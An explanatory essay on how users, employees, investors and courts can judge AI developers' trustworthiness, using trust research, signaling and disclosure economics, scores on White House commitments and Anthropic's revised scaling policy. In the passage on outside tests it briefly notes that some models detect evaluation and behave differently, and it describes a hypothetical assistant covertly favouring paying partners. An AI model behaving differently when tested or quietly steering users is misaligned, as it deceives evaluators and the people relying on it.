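# How assessments of AI developers' trustworthiness can guide users, employees, investors and courts

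## What it means to assess an AI developer

An AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases AI models. Many people have to decide how far to rely on a developer, but few can investigate it themselves. An assessor does part of this work for them by collecting evidence about the developer and judging whether its competence, motives and integrity justify relying on it.

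In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science* in December 2021, Avin, Belfield and colleagues wrote that better assessment of developers' trustworthiness could inform "user choice, employee actions, investment decisions, legal recourse" and emerging systems of governance. They make this claim in the first paragraph, then discuss how developers might produce evidence of good conduct. They offer no data on whether users, employees, investors or courts would act on such assessments. Two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI, so the article is also partly an insiders' account of how their industry might earn trust.

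The article condenses *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 59 authors in all, which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The report objects that more than 80 organisations had adopted ethics principles, but the principles were not binding and outsiders could not easily check whether a company's conduct matched them. It draws a comparison with air passengers, who trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, rather than its publicity about safety. The report concedes, with recent crashes in mind, that even these safeguards sometimes fail.

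For AI, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes starting with verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. Some of its sample claims meet that standard much better than others. An inspector could compare "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" with a company's logs, but it is much harder to say what would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests. Precision is only part of what makes a claim informative, since an untrustworthy developer can make precise claims too.

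A figure in the *Science* article contrasts two routes from developer to user. At present, the developer deals with users directly, and they often cannot verify what it tells them. Under the proposal, the developer gives evidence to outside evaluators, who examine it and share their findings with users. The seven mechanisms that support this route are red team exercises (specialists attack a system to find its weak points), audit trails (records of how the developer built and tested it), interpretability and explainability research, privacy-preserving machine learning, third-party auditing, bounties for outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of AI incidents. The first four improve the developer's own practice, and the last three give outsiders a reason to evaluate.

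Relying on an evaluator is useful because a developer cannot publish everything that bears on its conduct, such as private user data, whereas an auditor can look at restricted material and vouch for a claim. But users must then decide whether to believe the evaluator. Avin and colleagues accept that this applies to auditors, whose findings help only if people trust them and if a failed audit has consequences.

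### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people trust a developer is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust, and public opinion surveys measure only whether people trust it. The standard definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is a state of mind in the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party.

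Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, express the difference between trustworthiness and trust in probabilities. Trustworthiness is *p*, the probability that the other party will behave as the truster prefers at some later time. Trust is *q*, the truster's estimate of *p* today. They wrote this for AI systems, but it applies equally well to a company. They also add a threshold for *q* to fit the everyday view that one either trusts somebody or does not. Above that threshold, the person relies on the other party and accepts the harm if things go wrong.

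They don't say how high the threshold should be, but expected-value reasoning can supply it. Suppose relying on a developer brings a gain *G* if it behaves well, which has probability *q*, and a loss *L* if it behaves badly. Relying is worthwhile when *q* × *G* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *L*, or *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). Someone asking a chatbot for dinner ideas may have about as much to lose as to gain, and so needs *q* only slightly above 0.5. A hospital that could lose nine times what it stands to gain needs *q* above 0.9. The two can therefore accept the same assessment and rightly make opposite decisions.

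The estimate *q* can be higher or lower than *p*. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to people's numeracy, their earlier beliefs and experiences, their preferences about behaviour and evidence, and how much of the system's behaviour they can observe. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) explain that people who trust too much may rely on an assistant where it is unsafe or hand over private information, while people who trust too little miss out on useful services. They add that inequality widens if distrust is concentrated in groups that earlier technologies disadvantaged. The aim is therefore calibration, which Brundage and colleagues describe as confidence in proportion to the available evidence. Raising trust would be a mistake wherever *q* already exceeds *p*.

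Trust that perfectly matches the evidence still carries some risk because, as Manzini and colleagues observe, a person can have good reasons to trust a party that does not deserve it. An assessment can only improve those reasons.

### The product and the organisation behind it

Avin and colleagues adopt a distinction common in research on technology between trust in artefacts, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, and trust in people and institutions, which also rests on motives and integrity. *Keep Trusting* recounts a stronger view from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, who called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If he is right, tests on a model can establish how reliable it is, but only the people who made it can be judged trustworthy or not. Manzini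 and colleagues, all researchers at Google, are more willing to speak of trust in machines, partly because users can trust a system through the people who designed or checked it. On either view, the developer has to be assessed separately from its models.

An AI assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. Both conditions depend on the developer, which needs the competence to build a capable assistant and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

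A model can pass every test even when its developer has bad motives. In one example, an assistant books holidays for a user who thinks of it as a friend who knows their tastes, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. The assistant understands every request and makes only valid bookings, so it would get full marks on a test of booking accuracy. The fault lies in what the developer chose to optimise, and a tester who does not know about the payments has little reason to look for it.

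A test result describes one version of a model under the tester's conditions. The developer can later update the model, connect it to new tools, or change what it does with the personal information that users have confided. Some makers also get good results through dishonesty. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, which Manzini and colleagues cite as a betrayal of customers' trust. Conversely, a conscientious developer can release a model that does badly on a test and publish the score.

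For these reasons, Manzini and colleagues want evidence about the product's design, the organisation's practices and outside governance, and regard none of these as sufficient alone. One company often trains a model that another turns into a product, so there may be several organisations to assess. A favourable assessment of the model's developer does not show that the company selling the product is trustworthy.

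### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on what makes one party trust another, some of which listed as many as ten characteristics, and reduced these to three.

Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence within a specific domain. The domain matters because a firm that is excellent at training models may know little about medicine. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical AI assistant trained partly on posts from a forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. The developer may have meant well and kept every promise, but it lacked the competence for this job.

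Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. The holiday assistant is a failure of benevolence. This part of the model fits companies awkwardly, because Mayer and colleagues were thinking of something like a mentor's attachment to a protégé, and a firm with millions of customers has no such attachment to most of them. A developer may also be benevolent towards some groups and not others. For example, it may look after its business customers but care very little about the artists whose work it trains on.

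Integrity means that the trusted party adheres to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A developer lacks integrity if it publishes a policy of testing every model for dangerous capabilities before release and then skips the tests to meet a deadline. A developer that consistently puts profit above everything else does adhere to a principle, but it still lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

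*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) describes a later version of the model, by Dietz and Den Hartog, that adds predictability as a fourth characteristic. Mayer and colleagues had already argued that predictability is not enough. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, but nobody trusts him enough to bring it. A developer that abandoned its safety commitments whenever a rival released a model would also be predictable without being trustworthy.

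The three characteristics can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues discuss a capable manager who treats others badly but is generous to one favoured employee, who may well wonder how long the generosity will last. A large customer that gets excellent service from a developer with a record of misleading everyone else has similar reason to wonder. Mayer and colleagues also hold that a perceived lack of any one characteristic can undermine trust, and offer no formula for combining the three. This is a reason to be wary of a single overall grade, because an average lets high ability make up for low integrity even though, for many decisions, it does not.

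Some evidence suggests that the model applies to more than pairs of individuals. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tracked employees' trust in a company's top management for 14 months. During a nine-month quasi-experiment, the company introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and trust in management rose. Perceptions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. Because the study measured only trust, it doesn't show whether the managers had come to deserve more of it.

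### What the mechanisms cannot check

Avin and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their proposals: the mechanisms mostly do not address motives, which are crucial to some aspects of trust. In terms of the three characteristics, red teams, interpretability research and bounties bear mainly on ability. Audit trails, audits and incident reports can also show whether a developer did what it said it would do, which is a large part of integrity. The mechanisms provide almost no evidence of benevolence.

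The 2020 report avoided the difficulty by defining a trustworthy actor narrowly, as one that routinely provides sufficient evidence for its claims. A developer with selfish aims could meet this definition by documenting its claims well, and Brundage and colleagues accordingly say that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development. When they apply Mayer's characteristics to AI, they describe integrity as enough transparency and incentive to ensure consistent follow-through. This makes integrity easier to check, but it shifts attention from the developer's character to its circumstances. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) instead argues that integrity in AI development means doing what is morally right even when the law does not require it. If so, a clean compliance record is weak evidence of integrity, since fear of penalties would produce the same record.

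How much this matters depends on the decision. Manzini and colleagues describe a kind of reliance that doesn't require beliefs about motives. Patients, for example, have confidence in a hospital whose staff they have never met because of professional norms, certification and law. They report that some philosophers think reliance should rest on such guarantees when the parties' interests may conflict. For a firm that sends confidential documents to a translation model, a verified privacy claim and a contract are probably enough. An engineer deciding whether to spend five years at a developer has less to rely on, because the developer will face situations that none of its present claims cover, and the engineer can predict what it will do in them largely from its motives.

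Brundage and colleagues point out other limits that would remain even if motives were transparent. Narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones society cares about, so a score on one safety metric is easier to check than safety as a whole. People may ignore evidence they could have used, as consumers do when they value privacy but choose convenience. And when a claim turns out to be false, the people it harmed may lack the power to do anything about it.

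### Four audiences

Organisations tend to give evidence of their trustworthiness to the people who pay them. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024), a study of organisations that supply and adopt large language models, found that they presented signs of their ability, integrity and benevolence particularly to customers. It found no such signs from the adopting organisations towards their own employees or end users. Yet the people in the *Science* article's list need different things from an assessment, because they make different decisions, lose different things when they are wrong, and vary in how much technical material they can follow.

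| Audience | Decision | Cost of a wrong decision | Evidence they could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Whether to use a developer's models, for which tasks and with what data | Unsafe advice, exposed data or manipulation; or a useful service forgone | A short grade or label from a body they already trust; for business buyers, audit summaries and contract terms |
| Employees | Whether to join, stay, object internally or report a danger outside | Years spent on harmful work; or a career damaged over a mistaken alarm | The developer's written commitments, set against what they see at work |
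| Investors | Whether to fund the developer, at what price and on what conditions | Capital lost to accidents, lawsuits or bans; or a sound company passed over | Indicators comparable across companies and years, audited statements, incidents with their costs |
| Courts | Whether the developer took reasonable care or misled anyone, and what it owes | Victims without compensation; or a careful developer paying for harm it did not cause | Specific claims, dated internal records, and experts who can explain both under questioning |

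## When a statement or a score carries information

All four audiences know less about a developer than the developer knows about itself. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how such a gap can affect a market. Owners have learned whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

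In Akerlof's numerical version, the market disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average quality is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any price *p*, the cars offered are worth at most 3*p*/4 to buyers on average, so nobody will buy. Akerlof counts this lost honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to whatever cheated buyers lose.

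The model fits AI developers only loosely, since customers can see some of what they buy, such as price and speed. But the incentive problem still applies. Safety work costs money, and if customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, most of the benefit of being careful goes to the industry's reputation rather than the developer's own. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. Brands help because disappointed customers can stop buying. But customers often cannot trace a bad outcome to its cause, as Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on ratings and report cards. A hospital patient may not know whether the staff caused a bad result, and someone whose private data has leaked may never learn which company leaked it.

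### How far a result should move a belief

Suppose a customer thinks a developer is 50% likely to be trustworthy, and then the developer passes a test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new figure:

P(trustworthy | pass) = P(trustworthy) × P(pass | trustworthy) / P(pass)

In a group of 100 developers, 50 of them trustworthy, 90% of the trustworthy developers and 60% of the others might pass an assessment. Then 45 trustworthy developers and 30 others pass, so a pass raises a customer's estimate that a developer is trustworthy only from 50% to 45 out of 75, or 60%. If only 20% of the others pass, that is 10 developers, and the estimate rises to 45 out of 55, or about 82%.

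| Pass rate of trustworthy developers | Pass rate of the others | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

A trustworthy developer's chance of passing is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how easily an untrustworthy developer can pass. The easy test in the middle row still helps catch untrustworthy developers, because failing it cuts the estimate to 20%.

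The strength of a pass is the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.5 for the easy test and 4.5 for the hard one. The customer multiplies the odds that the developer is trustworthy by this ratio. Starting from even odds, passes on two easy tests give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but only if the tests are independent. If an untrustworthy developer that passes one is sure to pass the other, the second pass adds nothing. Nobody has a list of developers known to be trustworthy or untrustworthy from which to calculate these rates, so a reader has to estimate them by asking how an untrustworthy developer could have got the same result.

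### When a result is worth having

A test result changes what a customer does only if it moves the customer's estimate across their threshold for relying on the developer. A customer with a threshold of 70% will not rely on a developer at 50%, and a pass on the hard test would change that decision but a pass on the easy test would not. The hospital, with its threshold of 90%, should ignore both passes. A customer with a threshold of 40% already relies on the developer, so only a fail could change its decision.

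Switching costs mean that a test result must shift a firm's estimate even more to justify changing developers. Suppose a firm uses a developer it considers 60% likely to be trustworthy. Over the length of a contract, a trustworthy developer would bring the firm a gain of $100,000 and an untrustworthy one a loss of $100,000. The expected value of staying is 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $20,000. A rival developer starts at 50%, passes the hard test and rises to 82%, which makes its expected value about $64,000. Moving would gain the firm $44,000, less the cost of rewriting software and retraining staff. If this cost is $30,000, the firm should move. If it is $50,000, the firm should stay, and the test result has no value to it, however accurate, because it doesn't change the decision.

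Even with the lower switching cost, the firm should not pay much to have the rival tested. The rival has a 55% chance of passing, and a pass would leave the firm about $14,000 better off, so the test is worth roughly $7,500 before the result is known.

Dranove and Jin describe a study in which Jin and Sorensen used the same principle to value published ratings of health plans for retired US federal employees. The ratings led only 0.7% of the retirees to choose a different plan. Those who did gained about $160 a year each, but the average gain across all the retirees was $1.11. The calculation leaves out any comfort people took from learning that they had already chosen well.

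### Statements that cost nothing

A developer can write "safety is our highest priority" whether or not it is true. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models when such talk is still informative. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

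Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A customer wants to rely on the model exactly as much as its safety warrants, and the developer wants 10 points more reliance than that. The customer cannot believe an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it, but can believe a report of "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for the rest. The customer then sets their reliance at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer whose model is at 20 would like reliance of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly reports "low". If developers want 25 points too much, the cut-off drops to zero, all of them report "high", and the customer learns nothing.

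Most developers probably want people to rely on them as much as possible, however good or bad their models are. If so, a general assurance of safety should do little to change anyone's opinion. The same is true of a pledge about future conduct if the developer can drop it without penalty. An admission that a model is bad at some task is easier to believe, because it is likely to lose the developer business.

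### Signals that an untrustworthy developer would not pay for

Actions can carry information where words don't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes hypothetical employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are. Some applicants would produce work worth 2 and others work worth 1. Each unit of education takes money and effort worth 0.5 for the more productive applicants and 1 for the others. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

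The less productive applicants will skip education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, education would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive one with 1.25 instead of 1. Employers can then tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

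A developer's signal carries information when sending it costs a trustworthy developer less than it gains, but would cost an untrustworthy developer more than it gains. Suppose that letting outsiders inspect its safety records would win a developer $5 million of extra business. A careful developer would spend $2 million on staff time. A careless one would first have to put years of neglected work in order, at a cost of $8 million, so only the careful developer opens its records. But if the market grows and inspection becomes worth $10 million, the careless developer will pay for it too, and customers can no longer tell which developer is careful from its willingness to be inspected.

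Expense alone is therefore not evidence of trustworthiness, since a $2 million donation to a university costs every developer the same. Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another. Good safety research is easier for a developer with good researchers, so it is evidence of ability. It is much weaker evidence of integrity, since a dishonest developer can employ good researchers too. Signals can also be wasteful. If employers raise the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9, the more productive applicants need more education and employers learn nothing new.

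Guarantees can also separate good sellers from bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, discusses cars, whose construction is hard for a buyer to check but whose breakdowns are easy to see. If bad cars break down more often, a buyer who is offered less than a full warranty has reason to suspect the car is bad. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for data leaks, but a guarantee would not be useful for harms that nobody can trace to its model.

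### What silence reveals

A developer can withhold some facts but not fake them, such as a score that anyone can reproduce. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into those that follow Crawford and Sobel and those in which people can stay silent but cannot lie. In the second group, a person's silence is evidence about what they are withholding.

Suppose three developers have scored 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which. They will pay a developer $1 million for each point they expect it to have scored. Publishing a score is free.

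1. If all three stay silent, customers expect 60 from each and pay $60 million. The developer with 90 can get $90 million by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Customers now know that the two silent developers scored 60 and 30. They expect 45 from each. The developer with 60 can do better than $45 million by publishing, so it does.
3. Only the developer with 30 is left. Customers work out its score and pay $30 million, exactly what it would get by publishing.

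Dranove and Jin call this unraveling and credit the result to Grossman and to a paper by Milgrom from the same year. Grossman also covers vague claims. If a seller says a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a developer that reports a score of "over 60" probably did not score 80.

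The result depends on strong assumptions, including that disclosure is free. If publishing costs $20 million, the developer with 90 still publishes and keeps $70 million. The one with 60 would keep only $40 million by publishing, but would get $45 million by staying silent along with the worst developer. A silent developer may therefore be either mediocre or bad. Dranove and Jin attribute the general result, that only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982).

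The argument also requires claims that people can easily check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which any buyer can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to confirm. "Our model is the safest available" is like the doctor's boast. When developers can only make claims of this sort, a good developer cannot distinguish itself from the others, and the claims are again cheap talk.

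Customers also have to notice when a developer stays silent. If half of them assume that a silent developer is average, the developer with 30 gets $60 million from a naive customer and $30 million from an attentive one. That averages $45 million, so the developer has good reason to stay silent. Dranove and Jin suggest that something like this happens with hospitals, whose patients may keep believing that their own hospital is above average.

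AI developers may also not have run the test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) recounts Dye's 1985 finding that sellers with bad results stay silent to pass for sellers who have no results. Forcing sellers to publish their results can lead them to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. A law that made developers publish every dangerous capability they found, without requiring them to look, could have the same effect.

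In real markets, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory, many producers of higher-fat salad dressings left fat content off the label. When they had to add it, the fattiest dressings lost significant sales, so buyers had evidently not been assuming the worst. Only about half of US health maintenance organisations voluntarily reported their quality through the national accrediting body. Those that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality, so silence is evidence of poor quality but far from proof.

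### Certifiers that reveal little

If developers cannot prove their own quality, an outside certifier might be able to. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains.

Suppose the certifier charges the same three developers a flat fee of $30 million and sets a standard so low that all three meet it. Customers assume that any developer without a certificate is the worst one and pay it $30 million. They pay a certified developer the average, $60 million, so each developer is just willing to buy the certificate. The certifier earns $90 million, although customers learn nothing from the certificates. If it published exact scores, the worst developer would not pay for proof that it came last, and the certifier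 could earn at most $60 million.

A certificate that every developer can get belongs in the first row of the earlier table, where a pass leaves the estimate at 50%. It therefore helps to know how many applicants a certifier has turned down. A certifier that has never refused anyone may be lax, or bad developers may not apply because they expect to be refused. A certificate can even be a bad sign. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Edelman, who found that websites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He blamed this on TRUSTe issuing seals without much verification.

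Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The evidence Dranove and Jin collected is less encouraging, because competition also lets sellers look for a certifier who will rate them favourably. When the rating agency Fitch gained a larger share of the corporate bond market, ratings became more favourable to bond issuers and less informative. Who pays the certifier is another problem.

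A coarse grade can also have an honest purpose. Harbaugh and Rasmusen conclude in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier that wants to inform the public may do better with broad grades, because more sellers then agree to take part. Asseyer and Weksler point to Energy Star, a US label for efficient appliances with very few grades, which covers 96% of the country's dishwasher market. Credit ratings have about twenty grades, but only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with one. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, since dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways.

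### How readers and sellers have responded

The theory predicts that people will respond to a rating that tells them something new and ignore one that confirms what they already believed. This has held up fairly well. After New York began publishing report cards on heart surgery in 1990, highly ranked hospitals did not appear to gain much market share overall, but hospitals whose rank differed from their reputation saw significant changes. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) found a similar pattern on eBay's UK site. A "top rated seller" badge raised demand most where few other sellers had one and the seller had a short record. By the same logic, a favorable assessment should help an unknown developer more than a famous one.

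But people do not use all the information they get. General Motors employees responded to overall ratings of their health plans but not to specific quality measures. Patients choosing fertility clinics were more discerning, and seemed to realise that some clinics had high birth rates because they treated younger patients.

Ratings can do good even if few readers act on them, because sellers may improve in anticipation. When Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Dranove and Jin report that this was largely because restaurants and people cooking at home became cleaner, rather than because diners switched to cleaner restaurants. A calculation like the $1.11 for health plans would miss this benefit.

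Sellers can also raise their scores without improving the product. US nursing homes did slightly better on the aspects of care that a public report covered and worse on the ones it left out. Heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals to avoid very sick patients, whose deaths would have hurt their scores. Health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and Jin found no consensus on whether the benefits of public ratings outweigh harms like these.

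## What evidence about a developer exists

Developers write most of what an assessor can read about them. Outside testers, journalists and the victims of incidents supply some of the rest. The developer usually drafts even the documents that laws require. Signaling theory therefore applies to nearly all of this evidence.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

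Frameworks typically consist of if-then rules. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, the company will screen conversations with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) and guard the model against theft. Writing such a rule takes some expertise but doesn't show that anyone follows it. The rule becomes useful evidence later, when outsiders can compare the developer's conduct with a standard it chose for itself.

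That comparison is easier when the rule is specific. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that more capable models would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. An outsider can find out whether a listed control exists, but needs considerable expertise and access to judge whether an argument is strong.

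A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The test results are evidence of the model's abilities, and the card also helps show whether the developer ran the tests it had promised. But the developer decides how thoroughly to test. Anthropic (2026) admits, on the page where it logs changes to its policy, that some of its evaluations under the first version lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. In general, though, a model tested without these techniques can look safer than it is, and readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

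Even thorough tests may not settle how risky a model is. Explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. A statement in a system card that a model has not crossed a threshold may therefore be a judgement on which competent people would disagree.

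### Tests by outsiders

Government institutes, specialist firms and academics also test models. Their results are harder for a developer to slant, and giving them access is a risk that a developer with something to hide might avoid. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements by the end of 2024 giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models to assess risks.

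Outside tests also have weaknesses. The developer may choose the testers, the version they test and how long they have. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Slow studies also go out of date. Anthropic supported a large trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work, but says the results remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

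A test result is mainly evidence of ability. An assessor can learn more about integrity from what the developer did after a bad result, such as whether it delayed the release or published the finding.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models and to protect their unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

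Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies. They used only material the companies published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

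The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

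Companies scored best on disclosures that benefited them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI had the top score but got no credit for reporting its model's limitations.

Scores on protecting model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the individual companies' scores.) A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence about a company's security, not that its security was poor. A company may have good reason to keep its defences secret.

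A zero is stronger evidence that a company broke a promise if companies that keep the promise usually say so. Suppose half of all companies have good weight security, but only 40% of those describe it in public. Among 100 companies, 30 are then secure and silent, while 50 are insecure and silent, so a silent company still has a 30 in 80 chance, or about 38%, of being secure. Now suppose half of all companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and 90% of those advertise it, because a reward nobody has heard of attracts no reports. A silent company then has only a 5 in 55 chance, or about 9%, of offering a reward. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment too, and that is much stronger evidence against them than a zero on weight security.

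Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half made no models that produce either and could satisfy the indicators by default. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that undermined that step. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

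The scores also don't show that the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies report what they did as a result.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The White House commitments mostly concerned ordinary practice, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with a situation that had not yet arisen, in which the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that event. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

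The pledge was never quite unconditional, though many people had understood it that way. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

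Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also says that its thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the most demanding security standards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive pause.

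In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also kept the safeguards already in place. And it still promises to delay development of extremely capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
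- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen. An April 2026 update added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit the company to pausing. After further revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

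Critics object that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and treats the change as a question of trust. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report admitting high risk would not get the same reaction. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

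Even so, Williams and Freund came to favour the change on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but anyone who chose Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 because of the pledge still relied on something the company could withdraw by publishing a new document.

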